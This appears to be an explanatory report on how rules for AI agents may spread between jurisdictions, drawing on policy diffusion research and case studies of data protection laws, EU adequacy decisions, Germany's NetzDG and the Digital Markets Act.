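# How rules for AI agents are likely to spread between jurisdictions

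## What it means for a rule to spread

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information, plans, and acts through software tools or devices with limited human involvement. In 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents and China issued a national policy on them, while the EU applies its general AI law to them. Political scientists and sociologists have studied for decades how policies spread between governments, and their work can guide predictions about where rules like these may spread next.

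A company in Singapore might sell an AI agent that books and pays for business travel. If a consultant in Paris asks it for three nights in Shanghai, it reads her calendar and passport details, compares hotels, chooses one and charges her card. The EU AI Act, the general AI law that the EU adopted in 2024, covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU (Almada, 2025, *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*), so it applies to the seller. EU data protection law covers the passport and card details. Singapore has its own framework, and China has a national policy on AI agents. Singapore, China and the EU are each a jurisdiction, meaning a territory or body with its own power to make rules (a US state is another). The seller would like to satisfy all three sets of rules with one product.

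The Chinese policy and the Singaporean framework are agent-specific rules, meaning laws, official policies or official guidance that explicitly address AI agents. The AI Act and data protection law are general rules that also cover agents. Rules differ in legal force too, and rank roughly as follows from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binding, with penalties |
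| Regulation | A ministry or agency, using a power that a statute grants | Binding within the limits of that power |
| Policy document | A government | Directs officials; usually binds companies only through later rules |
| Guidance | A ministry or regulator | Explains the law or recommends conduct; ignoring it is not in itself an offence |
| Technical standard | A standards body, often private | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

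The EU calls the AI Act a "regulation", but its legislature passed it, so it belongs in the top row. A rule's practical force may not match its rank. A company may follow a voluntary standard more faithfully than a statute if its largest customer insists on the standard and nobody enforces the statute. The ranking still matters for counting because a rule can lose legal force as it spreads, so one country's statute may become only guidance in the next.

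### Diffusion, convergence and fragmentation

Policy diffusion is the process in which one government's choice of policy changes the chance that another adopts it. This is close to the definition in Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006) to a set of articles on how free markets and democracy spread in the late 20th century. Convergence means that rules become more similar over time, whether or not diffusion caused it. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, insists on distinguishing the two because diffusion is a process and convergence is one possible result. Diffusion can also make governments' policies less alike. Gilardi cites research on democratic movements that found some autocratic rulers tightened repression at home after seeing a regime fall abroad.

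Fragmentation means that rules stay or become so different that one product cannot easily satisfy them all. Not every difference has this effect. If one government requires a human to approve purchases above 100 euros and another requires it only above 1,000, a seller can use the 100-euro limit in both places. But if one government requires the seller to keep a full record of every purchase for five years and another requires it to delete the record after 30 days, no single design can satisfy both.

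### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

Simmons and colleagues sort the causes of diffusion into learning, emulation, competition and coercion, each of which leaves different evidence. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007) review the same four causes for sociologists in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*.

Learning is adopting a policy because its results elsewhere suggest that it works. Governments have to wait for those results, so adoptions come after a delay and then track the policy's success. Simmons and colleagues report this pattern for bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Governments were more likely to sign them in years when the treaties were associated with higher foreign investment. But governments do not weigh evidence neutrally. Another study in the same edited volume found that rich countries took note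 of evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy and discounted evidence that a larger public sector did. In the volume's conclusion, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons doubt that governments can gather and process the information that textbook models of rational learning require. Rules for AI agents are so new that few have results to learn from, though governments can draw lessons from older technology laws.

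Emulation is adopting a policy because of who else has it, regardless of its results. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) compares learning to a child who sees someone touch a hot burner and keeps away from it, and emulation, which it calls imitation, to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Emulators tend to move fast, borrow from governments they admire or feel close to, and copy text. Gilardi retells a case in which Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so literally that its law referred to the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. A government that had studied the results carefully might also copy the wording to save time, but these mistakes make emulation the more likely explanation. Another sign of emulation is a wide gap between adoption and practice. Simmons and colleagues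 cite a study of labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights, which many countries ratified but which raised welfare spending only in the developed ones.

Competition is changing a policy to win or keep trade and investment that other governments also want. If competition spreads a rule, countries should respond most to their direct trade rivals. A country that sells coffee to Europe should react when another coffee exporter changes its rules, but much less when a country that sells steel to North America does. Research on investment treaties found this pattern, with developing countries much more likely to sign once their closest rivals had. Garrett and colleagues find strong support for competition as well as emulation, especially where investors can see a direct link between a policy and their returns, as with taxes.

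With coercion, a stronger government or body attaches penalties or rewards to a policy, and a weaker one adopts or drops the policy because of them. The US federal government, for example, got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. The evidence of coercion is a threat, a deadline or a condition on a loan. Simmons and colleagues ask for proof of who applied the pressure, that this actor favoured the policy, and how the pressure was applied. Evidence of pressure does not prove that the pressure worked, though. Gilardi cites studies that found no link between World Bank lending and pension reform in Latin America, and notes that lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments, which makes coercion look weaker than it is. Some governments also welcome outside pressure as cover for an unpopular reform they already wanted.

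### Competition upward and downward

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep business. According to Simmons and colleagues, strict rules can last as long as rival jurisdictions regulate about equally, because companies gain nothing by moving. Then one government loosens its rules, for whatever reason, and the others fear losing investment and jobs unless they follow. This happens whether or not the looser rule really attracts business, as long as investors believe it does. Holzinger and Knill (2004) note that in theory such a race ends with everyone at the level of the most permissive country, or in special cases at the top.

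The political scientist David Vogel called the upward case "trading up", or the California effect. California tightened its limits on car emissions in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, and carmakers complied because they did not want to lose the state's buyers. By Vogel's account, which Gilardi quotes, exporters who have paid to meet a strict foreign standard then have a reason to want the same standard at home, where their local rivals have not yet paid. The argument works best for product standards, which govern the thing sold, because a government can turn away a car that pollutes too much but has less control over the factory that made it. Gilardi nonetheless reports research that found the upward effect for process standards, which govern how companies produce goods. The research also found a similar effect for labour rights, though it was stronger in the text of laws than in their enforcement.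 For AI agents, a rule on what an agent may do for a user in Paris would resemble a product standard, and a rule on how its developer trained it would resemble a process standard.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford turned the upward case into a theory about the EU. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad: de facto when companies follow them worldwide, de jure when other legislatures copy them. Almada lists five conditions for the de facto effect:

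1. The EU market is so large that foreign companies want to be in it.
2. The EU has the capacity to design rules and impose them.
3. The rules are strict enough that a product which meets them will probably meet the rules elsewhere.
4. Demand is inelastic, so regulation does not much change how many people buy the product.
5. The product is non-divisible, which means that a company cannot make a separate version for the EU, or finds that it does not pay.

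The travel agent may well fail on the last of these. If the seller can tell from an account that the user is in Paris, it can switch on an extra approval step there without adding it for users in Jakarta. If the EU rule changes how the company builds the underlying system, the company has to engineer two versions separately. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this early forking and treat its cost as a main reason for a company to sell the compliant version everywhere. Writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, they expected a de facto effect for some products, such as medical devices, and thought it less likely where markets are regional, as in credit scoring.

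They also name four routes to the de jure effect, which work through the mechanisms already described. Foreign legislators may think the EU text is good, which is learning or emulation depending on their reasons. The EU may promote its text in international negotiations. Companies that already comply worldwide may face little extra burden from a local copy of the rule, as in Vogel's account. And the EU may attach the rule to trade terms, which can amount to coercion.

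### Two tests

Shipan and Volden tested for all four mechanisms at once. They recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each of the 675 US cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000 adopted three kinds of antismoking rule: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. For each kind of rule, a city stayed in the data until it adopted one, which gave more than 32,000 observations. They then estimated how the odds of adoption in a given year varied with a measure of each mechanism, controlling for factors such as income, education, city size and the state's smoking rate.

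| Mechanism | Measure | Change in the odds of adoption, tested alone | Estimate with all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living under such a local rule | 49% higher for each extra ten percentage points | About a fifth smaller |
| Competition | People in cities within ten miles that lack the rule, relative to the city's own population | 14% lower with three neighbours of equal size that lack it | About a quarter smaller |
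| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the rule | Three times as high | Less than half as large |
| Coercion | A state law on the same subject; a state ban on local rules | 26% lower; 94% lower | About the same |

The last column shows that testing one mechanism at a time can mislead. Much of the apparent imitation of a big neighbour disappeared once the model also counted the other cities that had the rule. Imitation also faded quickly. When Shipan and Volden used conditions from two years earlier, its effect fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

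Competition affected only the smaller cities. For a city of 50,000 people with one neighbour of the same size, the neighbour's lack of a rule cut the city's odds of adopting one by about 4 percent, and the effect disappeared by a population of 147,000. Competition led small cities to hold back until their neighbours acted, but repeals were rare, so there was no race to the bottom.

The labels deserve some caution. Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn because they could not observe learning directly, and they defend this choice by noting that antismoking rules turned out to work. That defence would be hard to make for a rule whose results nobody yet knows. The 26 percent attributed to coercion may also partly reflect redundancy, since a city has less reason to pass a rule that its state already has.

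For the second test, Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, surveyed experts in 24 industrialised countries (21 in Europe, plus the United States, Mexico and Japan) on 40 environmental policies as they stood in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. They compared all 276 pairs of countries and scored how similar the two countries in each pair were in whether a policy existed, which instrument it used and how strict its numerical settings were. They then examined what predicted growing similarity over each decade.

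The average policy was in force in 11 percent of the countries in 1970 and in 78 percent by 2000. Average similarity between two countries rose from 4 to 56 percent of the maximum. Countries were much more similar in whether they had a policy (65 percent) than in its exact settings (33 percent), so governments with the same kind of limit often set it at different levels. The United States had 13 of the 40 policies in 1980, more than most countries, but only 17 in 2000, fewer than any other country in the group.

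Binding international agreements and shared membership of international organisations both predicted convergence. Hungary copied Germany's strict limits on heavy metals in waste water although no EU rule required it to, which Holzinger and colleagues attributed to communication between governments. Trade between two countries did not predict convergence, even for policies that affect the cost of traded goods. The rules became stricter over the 30 years, and Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) again found a race to the top in data for 24 countries up to 2005.

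This is good evidence against a general race to the bottom in environmental law, but weaker evidence that competition did nothing. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that governments expected a race and agreed on common rules to prevent it, in which case competition had its effect through the treaties. They also warn that a race may take place in enforcement, which they did not measure, and that taxes behave differently. Their measure of competition may miss some rivals, because two countries that compete for the same buyers in a third may trade very little with each other. Shipan and Volden did find an effect when they measured each city's exposure to the neighbours that could take its customers.

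### Why similar rules do not prove diffusion

Governments can issue similar rules at about the same time without copying one another. Suppose that a popular AI agent makes thousands of purchases that its users never approved, and that six governments issue rules on agent payments within two months. Each government may have acted alone. Their rules could also match because all six regulators took their definition of an agent from the same standards body, or from the documents of the one company whose agent they all examined. For example, Almada notes that the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A later law with the same definition may have taken it from the OECD rather than from the EU.

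It can be hard to tell whether similar rules spread from one place to another or arose separately. Researchers call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1889 objected to a comparison of marriage customs because some of the tribes might have derived them from a common source. Governments with similar voters and similar problems can also arrive at similar rules separately. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using data on 602 state policies. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of whether a state adopted a policy was whether nearby states had already adopted it. Adding measures of voters' opinions and of migration between states reduced the estimated effect of geography and demographics by nearly half. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been whether states under the same party's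 control have adopted the policy, and adding the same measures hardly changed that estimate. DellaVigna and Kim mostly describe these patterns and do not claim to have proved their cause.

The usual statistical answer starts from the assumption that every government decides alone and asks whether the data force a researcher to give it up. Gilardi describes the standard model, which in simplified form is:

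policy(*i*, *t*) = ρ × Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × policy(*j*, *t* − 1) + domestic conditions(*i*, *t*) + country effect(*i*) + year effect(*t*) + error

Here *i* is the government, *t* is the year, and the sum runs over all other governments *j*. The weight *w*(*i*, *j*) measures how closely two governments are connected, for instance by a border, trade or selling the same goods. The sum is an average of what connected governments were doing a year earlier, and ρ measures how strongly it predicts policy in *i*. If ρ stays clearly above zero with everything else in the model, the researcher has evidence of diffusion, and comparing different sets of weights helps show which mechanism was at work. The year effect accounts for an incident that hit every government equally, but not for one that hit only some, such as the customers of a single supplier. If those governments also trade with each other, the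 effect of the shared supplier will look like diffusion in the model.

Such models need data on many governments over many years, which agent-specific rules don't provide. The alternative is process tracing, which closely reconstructs a single decision from drafts, speeches, consultation papers and interviews. In the payments case, a researcher would check whether any of the six governments had a draft before the incident, whether governments unaffected by the incident also acted, and whether the texts share an odd phrase or a mistake found in only one earlier rule.

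## Data protection laws, 1973 to 2026

Data protection laws govern how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about people. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and such laws have been spreading long enough for researchers to test theories of diffusion on them. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, an average of 3.3 new countries a year (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Since 2020 the average has risen to 5.4.

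European bodies wrote many of the models for data protection laws. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced a treaty on personal data, Convention 108, in 1981. In 1995 the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive, which set goals that each member state had to write into national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour (Le, Tran and Nguyen, *Global norms and regional innovation*, 2025). Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Schwartz, *Global Data Privacy*, 2019).

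When the European Commission (the EU's executive) proposed the GDPR in 2012, 81 states already had a general data protection law, according to Saliou's *The European model* (2021), an article for France's data protection regulator. The GDPR therefore can't explain the whole trend, though commentators often credit it with doing so. Much of the activity has since shifted to amending existing laws. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf counted 12 countries that passed their first law in 2023 or 2024, and concluded for the first time in nine surveys that revisions now matter more than first laws.

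### How an adequacy decision works

EU law restricts the export of personal data. Suppose that a travel agency in Paris wants to store its customers' records on servers in another country. The simplest legal basis would be an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that the other country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Le and colleagues and Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

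1. The foreign government asks the Commission to assess its rules.
2. The Commission examines the country's data law and how well an independent regulator enforces it, along with the rule of law, human rights and international commitments. Since a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the protection has to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.
3. The two sides may negotiate over gaps, and the foreign government may change its rules.
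4. If the Commission approves, companies can send personal data between the country and the EU as freely as within the EU.
5. The court can later annul the decision.

Without an adequacy decision, the travel agency can use standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission has approved, but it has to draft new ones whenever it changes how it processes the data. Since 2020 it also has to assess whether the foreign government could access the data in ways that EU law forbids. A multinational can write binding corporate rules for transfers within its own group, though EU regulators have to approve them. Asking every customer for consent works only for occasional transfers.

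Much of this cost is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. An adequacy decision removes it for every company because the foreign government has already done the legal work. Le and colleagues conclude that adequacy gives governments their strongest incentive to put the GDPR's core rules into their own law.

Ferracane and colleagues used a model to compare trade between pairs of countries, controlling for other influences such as trade agreements. Countries with adequacy decisions had 6 to 14 percent more digital trade, depending on how broadly the researchers defined it. The EU's arrangements with the United States drove most of this result, so a smaller country cannot count on the same gain.

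The researchers also found a "club effect", in which countries with adequacy decisions traded more with one another. They compared Argentina and New Zealand with similar countries that had no such decision. Both had gained, Argentina through trade with the United States and New Zealand through trade with other members of the club. The data end in 2018, before the Commission approved Japan, Britain and South Korea.

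### Why governments adopted European-style laws

Adequacy counts as coercion in the sense diffusion researchers use, because it is a reward with conditions. The technology think tank ITIF, in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, goes further and calls the system "regulatory imperialism". It cites Japan, which already had a data protection law but had to accept supplementary rules for data from the EU before the Commission would grant it adequacy.

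Adequacy decisions are too rare to explain the whole pattern, though. ITIF counted 16 in force in January 2026, and only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, went to countries it places in the Global South. Kenya, India and South Africa had GDPR-style laws but no decision. Even excluding EU members, well over a hundred of Greenleaf's 172 countries have legislated without receiving one. Some may have hoped for a decision, but many must also have had other reasons.

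Schwartz examined the EU's negotiations with Japan and the United States. Japan sought EU approval of its national law. The United States had no general law to approve, so it agreed to two successive schemes that let companies volunteer to follow EU standards. Schwartz found that the EU's power to block data transfers gave it leverage, but that it was flexible in judging whether other countries' protections were adequate and accepted very different solutions.

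Schwartz adds two explanations that do not depend on pressure. Many people outside Europe came to find its ideas about data protection appealing, and EU law was easy to copy because a single "omnibus" law covers both companies and public bodies. Europeans chose that form in the 1970s to harmonise their own countries' rules and had no plans to export it.

If governments copied a model, their laws should resemble one another. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, measured this with two scores that run from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. One is the Jaccard distance:

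Jaccard distance = 1 − |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

Here *X* and *Y* are the sets of short text sequences that appear in the two laws. The fraction is the number of sequences that both laws contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two laws contain 1,000 different sequences in total and share 250, their distance is 0.75. The other score, cosine distance, treats each text as a vector and measures the angle between the two. McNicholas and Crum also scored pairs of older laws whose relationship historians already know, as reference points for interpreting the scores.

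| Pair of texts | Relationship | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | Known copying | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Two data protection laws, on average | | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| The US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | Known influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| US and German tax rules on charities | Unrelated | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The average pair of data protection laws is about as similar as the first US copyright law was to the British statute that influenced it. McNicholas and Crum found that the laws are growing more similar, with more near-copies than ever before. But the similarities are often regional. Barbados, like Antigua and Barbuda, lets organisations process data to administer justice or to carry out functions assigned by law. Zambia and Zimbabwe have a general "public interest" ground instead. Some governments may therefore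 have taken their text from a neighbour's adaptation of the European original.

McNicholas and Crum think emulation drove many recent adoptions, because governments copied laws without waiting to see their results. The data protection laws in the four most similar pairs were on average 3.5 years apart, compared with more than eight years for gambling agreements between US states and Native American tribes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two governments that each borrowed from the same European text would also produce similar laws a few years apart. A government that copied its neighbour's three-year-old law might also have learned from decades of European experience with the same principles.

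*The EU's Digital Footprint* (Zhang, 2025) covers three decades and records when Japan and Singapore first adopted an EU version of each of 28 kinds of provision, such as limits on how long a company may keep data. Japan had adopted 3 by 2005, 12 more by 2016 and another 2 by 2022. Singapore adopted 4, then 3, then 2 over a similar period.

Zhang attributes Japan's record mainly to socialisation, in which officials absorb norms through long contact with foreign counterparts. Masao Horibe, a key figure in drafting Japan's law, sat on the expert group that wrote the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines and later chaired Japan's data protection regulator. The EU and Japan also held regular talks on technology and, from 2013, on trade. Yet Zhang reports that Japan created the regulator partly to meet the EU's adequacy criteria, so the reward of an adequacy decision probably mattered too.

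Data protection rules spread to Singapore mainly through competition, which made the country's own rules stricter. Hong Kong, a rival trading hub, had passed a privacy law in 1996. In 2002 a Singaporean advisory committee warned that the country's voluntary code of 1999 could put local businesses at a disadvantage because it ignored the EU's limits on data exports. Singapore wrote a new code that year and passed a binding law in 2012, partly to strengthen its position as a trusted business hub.

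Zhang's counts probably understate Singapore's similarity to the EU. They include only newly added provisions, and Singapore's rules already covered consent, access and correction in 2002, which left fewer to add. Zhang also counts Convention 108 among the EU's texts although the Council of Europe wrote it, so some of the borrowing came from a wider European source than the EU.

Researchers disagree about how much of the spread came from Europe. Zhang cites work by Cervi that names the appeal of the EU's internal market as a key factor in the GDPR's reach. Corning (2024), in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, objects that this explanation neglects local politics. Corning found that increased online activity and rising threats to data security created local demand for new rules in the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The GDPR then served as a template for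 drafting them.

The two accounts are compatible if a government first decides whether to pass a law and then chooses a text to start from. Corning mainly explains the first decision, and the similarity scores are evidence about the second. If rules for AI agents spread in the same way, local incidents would strongly influence when governments act, and the texts available as models would shape what they write.

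### Where the laws still differ

Laws that look alike can work very differently. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) tracks GDPR-style laws by country and found several with little means of enforcement. Egypt passed a law in 2020 with detailed rights but had no regulator to apply it. Indonesia's 2022 law called for a supervisory body by 2024, but none existed in mid-2025. Uganda's regulator lacks clear penalties, and Zambia's law came without fines or an independent regulator. Such gaps can be a sign of emulation, but a government with little money could also have them after studying the policy carefully.

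Enforcement also falls short in Europe. Companies owed Ireland's data protection regulator more than 4 billion euros in unpaid GDPR fines in late 2025, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*.

Governments have found it harder to agree on state access to data than on rules for companies. The first EU-US scheme, Safe Harbor, began in 2000 and let US companies certify for themselves that they followed seven privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 because it did not sufficiently limit US authorities' access to Europeans' data. The Commission and the US government agreed on a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the court struck that down too in 2020. Le and colleagues explain that the judges objected to US surveillance law itself, which oversight procedures could not fix. The Commission approved a third scheme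 in 2023.

The 2020 ruling also makes adequacy harder to reach for Southeast Asian countries whose security laws give officials broad access to data. Companies in those countries can't fully solve the problem with contracts, because a contract between two firms does not bind a government.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, borrowed from the GDPR without accepting its limits on the state. Creemers, as summarised by Zhang, found that China had largely adopted the GDPR's consumer protections but explicitly rejected its premise that privacy is a fundamental right. According to CEPA, analysts see the law as a way to protect national security as well as individuals, and the Cyberspace Administration of China is its main regulator. China also tightly controls data leaving the country.

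Other governments have also borrowed selectively from the GDPR. *From fragmentation to interoperability*, a comparison of Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, calls the pattern there "selective transplantation", in which countries combine core GDPR principles with local priorities, such as security in Vietnam. India's 2023 law exempts the government from many of its duties, as CEPA notes. Vietnam's 2025 data protection law also contains provisions on AI, which the EU regulates mainly through a separate act.

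The United States still has no general federal data protection law. California passed its own in 2018 and strengthened it in 2020, and CEPA reports that European-style protections have spread to other states. A company that serves the whole country must therefore follow a set of state laws.

Conflicts over state access are the most likely of these differences to cause fragmentation, because a company cannot obey both governments when one requires it to hand data to officials and the other forbids it.

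### Whether strict rules drove investment away

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) partly tested the race to the bottom in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*. They used records for 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 to examine whether countries opened more or fewer data centres after restricting the export of personal data.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta first had an AI model read each country's law and rate it from 0, for no restrictions, to 6, for a regulator's approval of every transfer. A human reviewer independently rated 20 of the laws and agreed with the model every time. The GDPR scored 4, and 71 countries had reached that level or higher by the end of 2024. Kässi and Lehdonvirta then compared the number of new data centres in those countries, before and after they tightened their laws, with the number in countries that had not tightened theirs, including some that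 did so later.

| Group of countries | Change in new data centres per year | Relative to the earlier average | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.68 | +21% | None |
| More consumer-facing economies | +1.33 | +33% | 5% level |
| Less consumer-facing economies | +0.08 | Close to zero | None |
| Above-median GDP | +1.05 | +22% | 10% level |
| Below-median GDP | +0.01 | Close to zero | None |

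No group measurably lost data centres, and some probably gained them. A company that serves consumers handles a lot of personal data, and if it cannot easily send the data abroad, it needs to process the data at home. Two checks support this explanation. Cryptocurrency mining, which does not depend on personal data, showed no similar increase. Neighbouring countries showed no sign of gaining or losing data centres when one country tightened its rules, though this check could not detect moves to another part of the world.

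The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Testing several groups raises the chance of finding a significant result by luck. After Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for this, the results for consumer-facing and richer economies were no longer significant (p = 0.18 and 0.32). They became significant again when the researchers also capped extreme values (p = 0.001 and 0.007).

Data centres are an unusually favourable case for strict rules, because a restriction on exporting data pushes processing into the country that imposes it. In Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model, companies use less computing overall after the rules tighten, even where the number of local data centres grows. A software company might still choose to launch elsewhere. Their study is good evidence that governments could restrict data exports without losing data centres, but a rule that only raised the cost of building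 an AI agent would not create the same local demand.

### Costs for poorer countries

ITIF argues that copying the GDPR has harmed poorer countries. They need trained regulators, and their companies spend money on compliance that could have gone to new products. If the rules push companies to process data locally, that processing also uses scarce electricity and data-centre capacity. ITIF adds that most of these countries have not received adequacy decisions, so they bear the costs of EU-style law without the easier trade it is supposed to bring.

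ITIF also cites a study estimating that restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1 percent between 2013 and 2018 and Indonesia's by 7.8 percent. These estimates are little evidence of the GDPR's effects. They must mostly reflect other or earlier restrictions, because the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, South Africa's data protection law became fully enforceable in 2021, and Indonesia passed its law in 2022. The GDPR also doesn't require companies to keep data in the EU, although its conditions on transfers can make that the easier choice.

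Kässi and Lehdonvirta's results better support the critics. Poorer countries that adopted GDPR-level transfer rules took on the same obligations as richer ones but gained no measurable number of data centres. Ferracane and colleagues' findings also support the critics, since the trade gains went to countries with adequacy decisions. Neither study measured how much privacy people in poorer countries gained, and any such gains would count against the critics' case.

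### The EU's plans to loosen the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. In *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists worries about competitiveness, the spread of AI, and pressure from the United States and China as influences on the proposal. The European Parliament's summary of the bill, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, also gives competitiveness as the reason for acting.

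Some proposals are modest, such as those that would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach and let them use a single EU reporting point, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Digital Omnibus*. Others worried privacy groups much more. The campaign group noyb called the package "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", Agence Europe reported in *'Omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

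By March 2026, a draft compromise in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, had dropped several of the proposals that the digital rights network EDRi considered most dangerous, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole bill.

On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus. The position would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, which determines what the law covers, and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. Helen McEntee, an Irish minister, said the deal kept "high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise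 privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl (2026) countered in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the deal often made data easier to use at the expense of privacy. The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text.

Competition has thus begun to loosen the EU's rules, which other countries used as a model, though only slightly. The Commission judges foreign laws against the EU's own when it makes adequacy decisions, so a looser GDPR would make it easier for new applicants to qualify. Countries that copied the 2018 text would keep the stricter version until they amended it, and companies there could cite the EU's changes when asking for the same relief.

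## Laws on online platforms

Data protection laws cover almost every organisation that keeps records about people. Laws on online platforms, such as social networks, search engines and app stores, mostly cover a few very large companies, most of them American. These companies can afford to fight a law, and the US government has often fought alongside them.

### Germany's law on illegal posts

Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, on 30 June 2017, and it took full effect on 1 January 2018. It required large social networks to remove posts that broke any of 22 provisions of the criminal code, covering offenses from insults to threats of violence. Platforms generally had 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days for the rest. Fines ran up to 50 million euros (Hiiraan Online, 2018).

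By mid-February 2018, Russia, Singapore and the Philippines had cited the German law as a good example while considering laws of their own. The German law had been in full effect for six weeks, so they could not have known whether it worked.

The Danish think tank Justitia published its first count of countries copying the German model in November 2019. In less than a year the number almost doubled to 25, according to The Future of Free Speech's *The Digital Berlin Wall*, a summary from a Justitia project. Justitia's *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2020) added countries including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Cambodia, Pakistan and Brazil. The count is generous because it includes proposals as well as laws and requires only broad similarity to the German act.

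Countries that imitated Germany's law also made platforms liable for what their users post, but they often changed the definition of an illegal post. The Future of Free Speech lists categories such as "defamation of religions" and "anti-government propaganda", which officials can use against political opponents. Turkey's version took effect on 1 October 2020, when journalists there already faced arrest for social media posts (CPJ, *Germany revisits influential internet law as amendment raises privacy implications*, 2020). The law lets the government remove content and slow a site down until nobody can use it.

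In Germany the same method did much less damage. Justitia's *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019) found prominent cases of platforms removing journalism and satire, but no clear sign of a dramatic change in online freedom. German prosecutors and courts apply a criminal code much older than the law, and an independent judiciary can overrule them.

This looks like emulation, because governments acted before there were results from the German law and justified their own laws by pointing to a respected democracy. The German law's effect is harder to judge, because Russia and Turkey censored the internet before 2017 and would probably have tightened their control anyway. NetzDG gave them a ready-made method and an answer to foreign critics. Jacob Mchangama, Justitia's director, called the result a "regulatory race to the bottom", though these governments were not loosening their rules to attract business,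 as the phrase usually implies.

Germany repealed most of NetzDG in 2024, after the EU's Digital Services Act, a general law on illegal content and platform safety, took over its role. The repeal did not end the laws that other countries had copied from NetzDG.

### The Digital Markets Act abroad

Ordinary competition law punishes a dominant company after an investigation that can take years. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead lists in advance what the largest platforms must and must not do. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies with at least 7.5 billion euros in annual EU turnover or a market value of 75 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above its rivals' and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

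| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Progress | Main difference from the DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Digital Markets Act | In force November 2022; gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024 | |
| UK | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Passed May 2024; powers available from January 2025 | The regulator writes separate rules for each company |
| Japan | Smartphone software competition act | Passed June 2024; full effect December 2025 | Covers only mobile operating systems, app stores, browsers and search |
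| India | Draft Digital Competition Bill | Published March 2024; not before parliament by the end of 2025 | Close to the DMA |
| South Korea | Several platform bills | None passed by the end of 2025 | Varies between bills |

The British law has its own history, although the dates make it look as if Britain and Japan quickly copied the DMA. A review for the British government recommended special rules for the largest platforms in March 2019, 21 months before the European Commission proposed the DMA. South Korea passed a law against compulsory in-app payment systems in 2021, also before the EU adopted the DMA. Officials in all these places were reading the same expert reports and investigating the same companies, which makes this a good example of Galton's problem. India's stalled draft is the clearest case of borrowing.

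Governments can learn from the failure of an old policy before there is evidence that a new one works. Britain and Japan both legislated within about three months of the date when gatekeepers had to start complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, too soon to learn from its results. But they had many years of competition cases against Google and Apple, in Europe and at home, which suggested that fines after the fact came too late to restore competition.

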